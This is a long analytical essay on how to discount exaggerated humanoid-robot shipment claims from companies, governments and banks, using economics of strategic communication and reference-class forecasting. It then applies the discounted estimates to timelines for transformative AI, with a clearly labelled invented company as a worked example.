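One weakness of this comparison is that most humanoids can't yet do a factory job reliably, and a lower price doesn't fix that. The first subsidised solar panels already produced electricity, and early electric cars already carried passengers, so both mainly needed to become cheaper or better.

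Training centres are meant to collect the data that robot AI needs. CAICT cites an estimate that a breakthrough would require about 1.1 trillion tokens, or small units of data. A robot that records 24 tokens a second, for two useful hours a day and 300 days a year, produces about 52 million a year. Collecting enough in one year would take about 21,200 robots. On this view, a government that buys thousands of robots for data collection is meeting an industry need.

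That estimate assumes that robot models improve with more data as language models do, which is uncertain. Cameras and gloves worn by people can also collect some of the data far more cheaply. Even if the estimate is right, demand for robots to collect training data will shrink or end once the centres have enough data or working robots start to supply it. Public purchases today could lead to a large private market, but they aren't evidence that one exists now.

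### Rivalry as a reason for large numbers

The 2023 guidance describes humanoids as a new high ground in technological competition. Robot companies elsewhere cite China's progress when they ask their own governments for help. In March 2025 the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade group, joined companies including Tesla, Boston Dynamics and Agility in urging Congress to adopt a national robotics strategy, and warned that the United States could fall behind China. The next month South Korea's industry ministry launched the K-Humanoid Alliance of companies, universities and research institutes to make the country a leader in humanoids by 2030.

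Chinese makers ship nearly all of the world's humanoids, so the rivalry is real. But a company that wants a subsidy gains from quoting the largest Chinese figure it can find, and it has little reason to mention how many of those robots went to stage shows and training centres. Chinese officials can then cite the American or Korean programme as a reason to spend more, so governments can use each other's plans to justify their own even when robot makers have gained no new customers.

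### Questions to ask of an official number

- Does it count humanoids, all robots, or the revenue of every company connected with robots?
- Does it describe robots at work or the capacity to deploy them? If only a translation is available, look for the original wording.
- Who reports the result? Provinces and state companies had to report on the 2026 campaign by 30 November, and MIIT and the state-assets commission promised to favour strong performers in future policies and projects.
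- Could several governments count the same robot? One built in Minhang could appear in the totals for the district, Shanghai and China.
- Has a buyer awarded a contract with a quantity, a price and a delivery date, or has it only drawn up a budget?
- Who pays, and for how long? A customer that orders more robots after its subsidy ends is much better evidence than one that takes a subsidised first batch.
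- What will the robots do? Ten that plug in cables on a battery line tell a forecaster more about factory work than 100 that fold towels in a training centre.

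## Turning a claim into a discounted estimate

Officials, founders and bank analysts know things about robots that their readers don't, and most of them want those readers to believe large numbers. Economists have used models of this situation to explain why a claim from an interested party still contains information, and why it is hard to guess how much to correct it.

### What an interested speaker can convey

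Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a speaker who knows a number and a listener who doesn't. The speaker wants the listener to act as if the number were higher, the listener knows this, and exaggerating carries no direct penalty. Crawford and Sobel showed that the speaker can credibly convey only a range that contains the number.

A hypothetical maker will ship between 0 and 10,000 robots next year, and outsiders consider every number in that range equally likely. The maker wants them to believe a figure 1,000 above the truth. If they trusted exact figures, it would add 1,000, and they would soon stop trusting it. But it can credibly say whether the number is below or above 3,000. Outsiders then expect 1,500 or 6,500, the midpoints of the two ranges. A maker that will ship exactly 3,000 wants them to believe 4,000, which is 2,500 away from both midpoints,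 so it gains nothing by choosing one answer over the other. A maker that will ship fewer prefers the lower answer, because 6,500 is even further above the figure it wants them to believe.

The larger the conflict of interest, the fewer ranges a maker can credibly convey. A maker that wants to add only 200 robots to the reader's estimate can convey up to five ranges, while one that wants to add 2,500 or more can't credibly convey any information. A precise target from a heavily interested source may therefore be no more informative than saying "a lot".

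Listeners in this model are right on average because they know exactly how biased the speaker is. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) adds some listeners who believe whatever they hear. The speaker then inflates the number, and careful listeners infer the true figure while credulous ones overestimate it.

For example, a maker expects to ship 2,000 robots but wants readers to believe, on average, that it will ship 2,500. If a quarter of readers take its claim at face value and the rest believe the true figure, it claims 4,000, because 0.25 × 4,000 + 0.75 × 2,000 = 2,500. If only a tenth take the claim at face value, it has to claim 7,000 to get the same average. A more sceptical public can therefore face more inflated claims. Here the correct discount factor rises from 2 to 3.5, although the maker is aiming for the same average belief.

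As in Stein's model, careful readers can decode the claim because they know the speaker's incentives. In this model, they also know how many other readers are credulous. Real readers have to estimate the inflation from past claims. This model also assumes that the number has no upper limit, which suits a forecast for 2050 better than the output of a factory with a known capacity.

The discount should also depend on the penalties for lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* points out that most theories assume either that speakers can lie freely or that they can stay silent but not lie. Robot claims fall between these extremes, with distant targets close to the first and audited revenue close to the second.

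A company's actions can be better evidence than its claims if they cost more for a company that is bluffing than for an honest one. Suppose a robot maker offers to pay its customers $10 million if it ships fewer than 5,000 robots next year, and being believed is worth $4 million to it. If it has a 90 percent chance of reaching 5,000, it expects to pay $1 million, so the offer is worth making. If it has a 20 percent chance, it expects to pay $8 million, so it would do better not to make the offer. An expensive launch event doesn't help distinguish the two cases, because it costs the same in both.

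### Whether readers discount enough

Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, tested this by comparing New York Stock Exchange trades made just after analysts issued recommendations, mainly between 1994 and 2001. They treated trades below $20,000 as coming from individuals and those above $50,000 as from institutions. Fewer than 5 percent of recommendations were to sell, so an alert investor could have worked out that "hold" was bad news.

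Large traders seemed to treat each analyst recommendation as one step lower than stated. They sold after "hold", showed no clear reaction to "buy", and bought only after "strong buy". They discounted further when the analyst's bank had underwritten the company's shares. Small traders took recommendations literally and did not adjust for underwriting.

Investors who took the recommendations literally would have trailed the market over a year, by 4.5 percent if they followed analysts without underwriting ties and by 17.8 percent if they followed analysts with such ties. Large traders may also have known more about the companies, so better discounting may not explain all of their better results. But small traders could have noticed without inside information that analysts almost never said "sell".

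*Wealth Transfer Effects of Analysts' Misleading Behavior* (De Franco, Lu and Vasvari, 2007) found a similar split in 50 cases from the American settlement over biased research. While analysts were publishing views they didn't privately hold, small trades were mostly purchases and large trades mostly sales.

Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that people discount biased advice too little even after the adviser discloses the bias, and that disclosure can make the advice worse. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment, which involved 147 students. Some guessed the value of coins in a jar after seeing it briefly from about three feet away, and earned more for accurate guesses. Others examined the jar closely and sent them advice. Some of these advisers earned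 more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high.

| What advisers earned more for | Average advice | Average guess | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| A high guess, with the conflict hidden | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| A high guess, with the conflict disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

The jars held $18.16 on average. Disclosure raised the advice by $4, but the gap between advice and guess grew by only about $2.50. Advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected readers to discount the advice, or because they felt it was acceptable to mislead a reader who had been warned. The average guess in the bottom row is almost exactly right only because the students' tendency to undervalue the jars happened to offset the inflated advice. Individual guesses were further from the truth.

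A follow-up study with 261 people used house prices, which participants could judge better. The four houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested an average of about $204,000, compared with $236,000 from those with an undisclosed conflict and $255,000 from those who disclosed one.

Laboratory results on disclosure vary. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge that some experiments found benefits, but argue that those experiments made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying. An analyst who sincerely believes in a robot boom gives readers no such clue. The disclosures at the back of a bank's report are useful, but readers still have to discount its claims themselves.

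Another experiment in Cain's dissertation gave 112 students suggested answers that were 50 percent too high or too low to questions such as the population of the United States. The students' answers moved towards the suggestions even when they were warned that whoever supplied the number was trying to push their answer up or down, and the warning made no significant difference. A forecaster should therefore write down an independent estimate before reading the claim, or ask someone who hasn't seen it for one.

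### What project planners do

A reader can estimate how much to discount a claim by looking at how similar claims turned out. Flyvbjerg developed this idea into reference-class forecasting. A planner collects comparable past projects, measures how far each result differed from its forecast, and decides where the new project belongs in that distribution.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe the first practical use of reference class forecasting, on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh in 2004. Reviewers raised the promoters' cost estimate because a comparison with 46 rail projects indicated that it was too low. The size of such a correction depends on how much risk the planner accepts. According to *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), planners who accepted only a 10 percent risk of an overrun had to add 45 percent to the estimated cost of a road and 68 percent to that of a railway.

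Planners don't need to know whether past promoters were lying or merely hopeful, because the record of past claims includes both kinds of error. They can also use this record to correct for selection if the old claims reached the public in the same way as the new one. If the new claim comes from a headline, the reference class should consist of claims that also made headlines.

The planner can still spoil the estimate at the last step by deciding that this project is safer than the others. Flyvbjerg's *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) warns that such an adjustment can bring the optimism back unless it rests on objective evidence. Two years of deliveries on schedule might justify an adjustment, but a claim that the company has better AI does not.

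The UK Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* recommends adjusting estimates with results from past or similar projects, and offers generic percentages for planners who lack that data. It adds 2 to 24 percent to the cost of standard buildings, but 10 to 200 percent to the cost of equipment and development projects. The upper figures reflect average past errors at an early stage of planning, so equipment and development projects had typically cost about three times their early estimates.

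Producing humanoids is more like developing equipment than constructing an ordinary building. But the Treasury's percentages apply to costs, so they can't be used directly as discounts on shipments. They do show how much wider the allowance should be for something new.

A robot forecast needs to be divided by a discount factor, rather than increased as a construction cost estimate would be. If nine past targets from companies like Northmoor, the invented robot maker, were too high by factors of 1.2, 1.7, 2.4, 3, 4, 5.3, 6.5, 9 and 13, the median, 4, would be the discount factor for a best guess. A supplier that wants only a 10 percent risk of building too many parts should divide by about 11 instead.

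### The procedure

Suppose Northmoor announces "100,000 robots by 2030".

1. **Restate the claim as one quantity and one date.** Northmoor might mean total production, yearly capacity or yearly shipments. If its filings show that it means shipments, the claim becomes "100,000 robots shipped during 2030".
2. **Identify what the source gains.** Northmoor is raising money, so it gains from a high number now and risks little before 2030. This tells the forecaster which old claims to compare it with. It doesn't supply a discount by itself.
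3. **Find past claims of the same kind.** The best matches are shipment targets four or five years ahead from young hardware companies. One-year forecasts are easier to find, but their errors are usually smaller.
4. **Set a discount factor and a range.** The nine invented targets give a factor of 4. The SPAC evidence on startups offers a rough check, since five years of projected growth exceeded what comparable firms achieved by a factor of 2.4 at median rates and about 8 at average rates.
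5. **Combine the result with an independent estimate.** If makers ship 54,000 humanoids in 2026 and shipments grow 70 percent a year, the 2030 total will be about 450,000. Northmoor's 600 robots would have been a thirtieth of the 18,000 shipped in 2025, and a thirtieth of 450,000 is 15,000.
6. **Record what would change the answer.** To get from 600 robots in 2025 to 100,000 in 2030, Northmoor would have to ship about 4,600 in 2027 if it grew at a steady rate. If it ships fewer than 1,000 that year, the discount should rise.

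An independent estimate cannot use the claim or anything built on it. A market forecast made by adding up makers' targets would not be independent, because the total would include Northmoor's 100,000.

### The formula

Combining estimates on a logarithmic scale makes sense because forecast errors tend to multiply. On this scale, estimates of double and half the true value have errors of equal size. The spread of each estimate is a standard deviation in natural logarithms. A spread of 0.8 means the truth has about a two-thirds chance of lying within a factor of 2.2 of the estimate, because e^0.8 ≈ 2.2.

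Let *C* be the claim, *D* the discount factor and *s* the log error that remains after discounting. Let *M* be the independent median and *t* its log spread. Then:

weight on the claim: *w* = (1/*s*²) ÷ (1/*s*² + 1/*t*²)

combined median = exp[*w* ln(*C*/*D*) + (1 − *w*) ln *M*]

combined log spread = 1 ÷ √(1/*s*² + 1/*t*²)

The estimate with less error gets more weight. For Northmoor, *C* is 100,000, *D* is 4 and *M* is 15,000. *s* is the log spread of the nine old targets, about 0.8. *t* combines an assumed log error of 0.6 in the world total with one of 0.36 in Northmoor's share. If the two errors are unrelated, *t* is √(0.6² + 0.36²) ≈ 0.7. All of these inputs are illustrative.

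The discounted claim is 25,000. Its weight is 1.56 ÷ (1.56 + 2.04), or about 0.43, and the combined median is about 18,700. The log spread is 0.53, so the 90 percent range runs from about 7,900 to 44,500. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Input changed | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18,700 | 7,900–44,500 |
| Discount factor of 2 | 25,300 | 10,600–60,100 |
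| Discount factor of 8 | 13,900 | 5,800–33,000 |
| Claim's log error of 0.4 | 22,000 | 12,500–39,000 |
| Claim's log error of 1.6 | 16,300 | 5,700–46,800 |
| Independent median of 5,000 | 10,000 | 4,200–23,900 |
| Independent log spread of 1.4 | 22,000 | 7,000–69,100 |

Doubling the discount factor lowers the median by only about a quarter, because the median also depends on the independent estimate. A forecaster with a decent independent estimate therefore doesn't need a precise discount.

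The formula narrows the range even when the estimates contradict each other. If the independent median were 1,000, the combined range would run from 1,700 to 9,600 and exclude both the independent median and the discounted claim. A gap that large means at least one input is probably wrong, and the forecaster should find out which before combining them.

It also leaves out the chance of no shipments. If Northmoor has a 30 percent chance of closing before 2030, and the 18,700 applies only if the company survives, the overall median falls to about 13,900.

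### When five sources count as one

A forecaster may find Northmoor's figure in five places and want to give it five times the weight. That would be right only if the five sources made unrelated errors. If *n* equally reliable sources have errors with a correlation of *ρ* between each pair, they are worth

*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

independent sources. Five sources correlated at 0.8 count as 5 ÷ 4.2, or about 1.2. Even a thousand would count as only 1.25.

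Suppose all five sources give 100,000 and the forecaster divides each by 4. Treating them as independent would produce a median of 22,500 and a range of 13,300 to 38,000. Counting them as 1.2 sources gives a median of 19,100 and a range of 8,300 to 44,000, almost the same as for one source. The main harm from treating repeated claims as independent is that it makes the range too narrow.

Nobody has measured this correlation for humanoid forecasts, so 0.8 is a guess. If four articles quote the same press release, the correlation is 1 and they count as one source. Two research firms that use different methods but ask the same makers for data have a correlation somewhere between 0 and 1.

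### Bank of America's 1.2 million

Bank of America expects makers to ship 1.2 million humanoids in 2030. To reach that from IDC's count of 18,000 for 2025, shipments would have to multiply by about 2.3 every year for five years, or by about 2.8 starting from the IFR's count of 7,000.

The higher rate makes the forecast look less plausible, but the IFR's narrower count is probably the wrong base for the forecast. A critic could choose that smaller base to make the forecast look absurd, and a promoter could choose the larger one to make it look modest.

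By the latest counts, makers are on course to ship about 54,000 robots in 2026, three times IDC's figure for 2025. Shipments would then need to multiply by about 2.2 each year for four more years. Worldwide electric car sales grew from roughly 50,000 in 2011 to 550,000 in 2015, multiplying by about 1.8 each year. At that rate, humanoid shipments would reach nearly 600,000 in 2030. Electric cars were an unusual success, so even growth of 70 percent a year, which gives 450,000, is a generous middle estimate.

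The discount can be based on the bank's own forecast of 90,000 robots for 2026, which will probably prove 1.5 to 1.7 times too high. To reach the bank's 2030 figure of 1.2 million, that number would have to multiply by about 1.9 each year. If that growth rate is right, the 2030 figure is also 1.5 to 1.7 times too high. If the growth rate is too high as well, the error is larger. A discount factor of 2 is reasonable, with a log error of 0.9 because it rests on one bank and one year. That range includes the possibility that the bank's forecast is too low.

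Combining the discounted estimate of 600,000 with an independent estimate of 450,000, which has a log spread of 0.6, gives a median of about 490,000 and a 90 percent range of 220,000 to 1.1 million. The chance of reaching 1.2 million is about 4 percent, or about 9 percent if the independent estimate's log spread is 0.9. Shipments in 2027 will be an early test. At a steady growth rate, the bank's forecast requires about 117,000 that year, while growth of 70 percent would give 92,000.

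### Discounting too much

Readers who distrust robot claims can overcorrect, often by discounting for the same bias twice. For example, the Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* measures optimism bias in British rail projects against cost estimates that exclude contingency, the money planners set aside for surprises. A bias of 20 percent therefore doesn't mean planners underestimated the full budget by 20 percent. With the existing uplifts and contingencies included, costs had risen by an average of only 7 percent between planning stages.

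The equivalent error with robots is to discount a figure that an analyst has already cut. If a bank reduces Northmoor's 100,000 to 25,000, a reader who divides by 4 again will get 6,250. A reader can also make this error by multiplying separate discounts for being a startup, raising money and making bold promises. The old startup targets behind the factor of 4 mostly came from companies doing all three, so the factor already largely accounts for them.

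Another way to overcorrect is to treat a motive to exaggerate as proof that the claim is false. As the claim's log error grows, its weight falls towards zero and the combined estimate approaches the independent estimate of 15,000. Complete distrust is a reason to drop the claim from the calculation, but is no reason to go below 15,000.

A motive to exaggerate makes a surprisingly low claim more informative, as it did with Agility's disclosure of its small sales. If Northmoor had every reason to exaggerate and still promised only 10,000, dividing by 4 and combining the result with the independent estimate would give about 6,900.

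### Sceptics' interests

People who publish low numbers can also gain from them. The International Federation of Robotics, source of the lowest count for 2025, elected Jane Heffner of Teradyne Robotics as its president in 2026. Her vice-president heads the robotics division at Stäubli, and her predecessor came from Fanuc. These companies' robot sales come mostly from conventional machines, and a factory that expects cheap humanoids soon may delay buying a robot arm.

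The IFR also benefits when any kind of robot attracts attention, so it has incentives both to overstate and to understate its count. Nobody has shown that these incentives affected the count, and a reader should correct for the gaps in coverage before assuming bias.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks is one of the best-known critics of humanoids. He co-founded Robust.AI, which makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he gains if customers decide legs are unnecessary. Competition for staff gives him another interest. In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, he writes that roboticists notice which companies are trying to poach their employees.

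Readers can check his arguments without relying on his reputation. He argues, for example, that robots won't get cheaper the way computer chips did, because engineers could keep shrinking the currents in a chip, but a robot's motors still have to lift real loads. He expects prices to fall by a factor of four at best, which would lower the average humanoid's price from about $30,000 to $7,500. Over 10,000 hours of work, that is 75 cents an hour before repairs and electricity. Sales could therefore still be large at that price if the robots could do the work.

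His points about touch and deployment are stronger. Human hands rely on a rich sense of touch, and Brooks says nobody is collecting the data robots would need to imitate it. He first rode in a self-driving car on a freeway in 2012, and 13 years later such cars carried passengers in only a handful of American cities. A forecaster persuaded by this could lower the assumed growth in humanoid shipments from 70 to 40 percent a year, which would cut the independent estimate for 2030 from 450,000 to about 210,000. The cut should be smaller if shows and laboratories keep buying most of the robots, because these buyers have less need for dexterous hands.

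## Using discounted robot estimates in timelines for transformative AI

Many AI timelines give a date for something that needs no robots. Cutting a 2030 forecast from 450,000 humanoids to 210,000 may therefore make no difference to someone forecasting AI, even though it would matter a great deal to a company that makes the robots' motors.

### Which timelines need robots

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, says that much of the apparent disagreement over when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive comes from differences in definition. AGI roughly means AI that can do most of the work people do, but some definitions leave out physical work.

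The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains one of these. To qualify, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every "primarily non-physical occupation", on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happens at all. A system could meet this definition without doing any physical work, so a forecaster who halves an estimate of humanoid shipments should not change this date as a result.

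Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, has two AGI questions, and only the harder one involves a robot. The easier one, about "weakly general" AI, began as *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. It requires a single system to pass a conversation test, solve common-sense sentence puzzles, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The harder question's criteria include a two-hour conversation with judges who try to expose the machine, and the assembly of a 1:8 scale model car by a robot. The prediction market Manifold copied these criteria in *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

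*Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, objects to the harder question because robotics lags behind other AI, so a system could automate a lot of research before it could build the car. In February 2026 Metaculus forecasters gave a 25 percent chance that a system would meet all the criteria by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033. Building the car would take only one robot in one laboratory, so this forecast should move on news that robots have become more skilful, but not on news of a bigger factory.

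Transformative AI, in Karnofsky's sense, is a larger event, and how many robots it needs is unclear. AI might bring it about through research and office work alone. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues for a physical route. Factories today have little use for many more machines because workers to run them can't be manufactured. If AI-controlled machines did the work, the economy could build its own workforce, and Binder calculates that physical output could double roughly every year. That would take millions of robots, but many would be arms, cranes and excavators, which a humanoid forecast leaves out.

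Some accounts of explosive growth begin without robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes a first stage in which AI directs human labourers through cameras and microphones. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it and office staff moving into manual jobs would double it again, about tenfold in total. These factors are rough, and the best firms may owe part of their lead to better equipment, which advice can't supply. A participant in the online discussion *Thoughts on AI 2027* makes a similar point about robots, noting that billions of people can already follow instructions.

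### What the growth accounts assume

For the next stage, when robots build robots, Davidson and Hadshar prefer an estimate that uses no figures for humanoid robots. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the paper misprints both as billions). At that rate, factories would need about two years to produce as much value as their buildings and equipment are worth. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.

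Their second estimate is the time a humanoid would take to earn back its cost. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. They assume that a robot would do six times as much work, because it works around the clock and outperforms the average worker. It would therefore earn $240,000 a year and recover a cost of $100,000 in five months. After allowing for the expense of building factories quickly and for savings on human staff, they again estimate about a year. The robot's cost comes from a Goldman Sachs article. Doubling it would lengthen the initial payback time from five months to ten but leave their preferred estimate unchanged.

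Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* estimates potential robot production from the weight of cars made today. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kilograms each. If converted car factories were half as efficient at making 80-kilogram robots, they could produce about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds to a billion. He thinks the conversion might take less than five years. Current robot production affects only his slower scenario, in which output doubles every year and takes 17 years to rise from 10,000 to a billion. If the true starting figure were only 1,000, this scenario would take 3.3 years longer. In fact 10,000 was too low, since makers shipped at least 16,000 humanoids in 2025. A reader replied with the more serious objection that robots, like surgical machines, need precise parts and long calibration, and that getting from the laboratory to mass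 production would take 20 years.

In the scenario *AI 2027*, factories make a million robots a month by the end of 2028, after superintelligent AI has begun directing the economy. An appendix bases this on how factories converted to war production in the Second World War, and assumes AI could convert them about five times faster. It also estimates that Tesla's Shanghai plant makes its own weight in cars in less than a year, based on Tesla's car output rather than its promises about Optimus.

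*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, uses a humanoid maker's target to estimate how much factory space robots need. It discounts Agility's goal of 10,000 robots a year from a 70,000-square-foot factory to 60 percent, which gives about 0.09 robots per square foot. At that density, 10 million robots a year would need about 110 million square feet. The report puts the factory's current output at 150 to 500 robots, and even 500 would imply 13 times as much space. Still, car plants make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot, so the estimate doesn't depend on Agility alone.

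The agreement among these accounts is weaker evidence than it looks because they are not fully independent. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting their preferred method and cite Todd, while *AI 2027* refers readers to a related Forethought report and basically agrees with it. The three accounts of an economy that doubles in about a year are therefore closer to two independent accounts.

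None of them rests mainly on company or bank forecasts, so discounting those forecasts has little effect on the estimated speed of growth once it starts. But they all assume robots that can do the work, and a reader who relies on a robot maker's date for when robots will be able to do it makes the timeline depend on marketing again.

### From a discount to a delay

A discount on robot numbers can be turned into years. Let *D* be the discount factor and *g* the number by which output multiplies each year. If true output is always the claimed output divided by *D*, it reaches any given level only after growing by a further factor of *D*. So *g* raised to the power of the delay equals *D*, which gives

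delay in years = ln(*D*) ÷ ln(*g*)

If output triples every year, a tenfold discount delays the date at which it reaches a given level by about 2.1 years (ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or 2.303 ÷ 1.099). If output grows by half every year, the delay is about 5.7 years. The fastest growth rate in the table is the recent trend that Denain and Rivière found for humanoids, and the slowest is the one they found for industrial robot arms.

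| Yearly growth in output | Discount factor of 2 | Discount factor of 4 | Discount factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold (humanoids, 2022–2025) | 0.5 years | 1 year | 1.7 years |
| Threefold | 0.6 years | 1.3 years | 2.1 years |
| Twofold | 1 year | 2 years | 3.3 years |
| 50 percent | 1.7 years | 3.4 years | 5.7 years |
| 9 percent (robot arms) | 8 years | 16 years | 27 years |

Discounting Bank of America's forecast of 1.2 million humanoid robot shipments in 2030 and combining it with an independent estimate reduces it to about 490,000. This 2.4-fold reduction equals a delay of about 1.7 years if shipments grow 70 percent a year. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. For a timeline that requires both AGI and robots, the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive is far larger than the correction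 for the bank's optimism.

### When the formula fails

The formula works only if the forecaster has the right growth rate. According to the technology site Wccftech, Musk said Tesla was aiming for 50,000 to 100,000 Optimus robots in 2026 and ten times as many the year after. At that growth rate (*g* = 10), a tenfold discount delays the forecast by only one year, so a reader who discounts Musk's number but keeps his growth rate will conclude that exaggeration hardly matters.

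Musk's optimism has also shifted toward how fast production will grow. Fortune (2026) reports that in January he expected production to be "agonizingly slow" at first and eventually "insanely fast". A discount based on the first year's target would miss most of the error in a forecast like that.

A safer timeline starts from a counted number and uses an independently chosen growth rate. If output multiplies by *g* each year, the time to grow from *N* robots a year to *T* is ln(*T*/*N*) ÷ ln(*g*). From the 54,000 humanoids that makers may ship in 2026, reaching 10 million a year takes 4.8 years if output triples annually, 7.5 years if it doubles and 12.9 years if it grows by half. A forecast that assumes tripling when output grows by half will therefore be about eight years too early, even if the starting count is right.

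The formula also fails when the robots can't do the work. Suppose a discount moves the arrival of 10 million robots a year from 2031 to 2033, but robots won't be able to do most factory jobs until 2036. The two-year delay then doesn't affect when those jobs can be automated. Makers would probably not build that many anyway before the robots could do the jobs.

Denain and Rivière assume that production speeds up after robots become useful. In their main scenario, demand jumps at the end of 2027, manufacturers spend much of 2028 building factories, and output could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible. A forecaster can move the whole scenario later, but must first estimate when robots will become skilful enough to be useful.

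### Skill, volume and usefulness

A headline about 10,000 robots entering factories combines three claims, any of which can be wrong on its own: that the robots have the skills for the work, that someone can build them at an acceptable price, and that customers gain by using them.

Northmoor shipped 600 robots, and 40 of them carry boxes for a customer. Suppose each of the 40 works 60 hours a week, compared with a person's 40, moves at half a person's speed, and loses a fifth of its value because staff spend time helping it. Together they do the work of 40 × 1.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 24 people. Davidson and Hadshar assume that each robot does the work of six people, but they are describing robots run by far better AI. A modeller who applied that figure to all 600 Northmoor robots would get 3,600 workers, which is 150 times too many.

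The best evidence of skill would be tests run by someone other than the maker, on tasks the robot has not practised, with every attempt counted. Makers mostly publish their own results. In April 2026 the robotics company Generalist announced GEN-1, a model that it says reaches "production-level success rates". Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) puts the rate at 99% in its headline. At that rate, a robot would fail five times in a day of 500 attempts. That might be fine if an attendant can pick up a dropped box, but it would be expensive if each failure stopped a car assembly line.

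The rate of human intervention measures this better, provided it counts interventions by remote operators. For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report how often a person had to take over. Comparable public figures for humanoids are hard to find, and one year of them would be more informative than any number of demonstration videos.

Remote control also helps test whether humanoid robots are limited by their AI or their hardware. Binder argues that hardware is not the obstacle, since people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s and surgeons have operated through machines. But he adds that this was worth doing only where a person couldn't be present. If today's humanoid hardware were good enough, companies should be able to hire people in low-wage countries to run the robots remotely in ordinary warehouses, and few seem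 to do so. Slow connections and clumsy controls may partly explain this. Even so, it counts against the view that better AI would make existing humanoids useful immediately, and Tesla still lists Optimus's hands as a problem.

Production volume is the easiest of the three inputs to check. Several firms count shipments, IDC tracks average prices, and the supply of parts limits how many robots can be built, whatever companies announce. Denain and Rivière found that the tightest limit comes from reducers, the gears that trade a motor's speed for force. Suppliers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a fairly simple humanoid needs six, so current output would be enough for 500,000 humanoids even if no other industry bought any. A million robots, the top of Musk's range for 2027, would need twice that supply if each Optimus also used six. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least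 double by 2028, but suppliers' actual deliveries are better evidence than their plans.

A forecaster can judge usefulness by hours of paid work and by orders from customers who have already tried the robots. Figure's robot at BMW did less work than one full-time job, but BMW's plan to use the next model is a modest sign of repeat demand. According to *2030 human robot coexistence economic model*, a minor web page whose figures probably come from the companies, Figure's robot loaded 90,000 parts, while Boston Dynamics' less prominent Stretch has unloaded more than 20 million boxes. Stretch is an arm on a wheeled base. If machines like it take over warehouse work first, a timeline based on humanoids will miss much of the automation.

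How useful the robots are also affects how many are shipped in later years. *UBS Identifies When Humanoid Robots Will Invade Factory Floors* (2026) says that the bank's forecasts for 2027 and 2028 could prove too low if industrial robots make significant progress. Shipments that depend on demand from stage shows and laboratories can grow quickly for a few years and then stall for lack of buyers.

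### If AI speeds up robotics

Every discount in the earlier sections is based on companies run by people and research done by people. If AI takes over much of that research, the old record may be a poor guide, and dividing every claim by ten could produce a less accurate forecast than accepting them all.

This possibility deserves weight because sceptics have already made serious mistakes about software. 80,000 Hours recalls that in 2022 AI researchers expected AI to write simple Python code by around 2027, and that it could arguably do so in 2023. By August 2026, according to Binder, researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. He also points out that the general methods behind progress in language and vision have worked for handling objects. A smaller warning came in 2026, when two of three bank forecasts of robot shipments proved too low.

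A given discount also delays the timeline less when production grows faster. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make robot production expand two to ten times faster than in past expansions. A tenfold discount adds 3.3 years if output doubles every year, but only four months if it doubles ten times as fast. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up?* makes a more extreme guess, that production would reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. The commenter admits to setting aside possible biases in that guess, so it is best treated as the fastest end of the range.

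There are good reasons to expect physical work to lag. Data on how people move and handle things costs more to collect than text, as Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge. A new factory takes at least six to nine months in China and usually two years or more in the West. Denain and Rivière expect robots to speed up the building of other robots only after makers have deployed many capable ones. Brooks notes that even free software spreads slowly. Microsoft adopted Linux only in 2012, about two decades after its development began, and he says hardware takes longer still. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy Lee discuss Waymo, which has self-driving technology that basically works but will need years to build enough cars and win approval to replace most taxis.

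These objections limit how fast robots could spread, but they don't rule out a sharp change from the past. A forecaster can keep two scenarios and give each a probability. If shipments start at 54,000 in 2026 and grow 70 percent a year, they reach 10 million around 2036. If they quadruple every year because AI has transformed robotics, they get there around 2030, at the top of the range that Denain and Rivière call plausible. Someone who gives the fast scenario a 20 percent chance should still have a median of about 2036. Averaging the growth rates would produce a date in between that neither scenario supports. The historical discount belongs only in the slow scenario, because applying it to the fast one would assume that AI has changed nothing.

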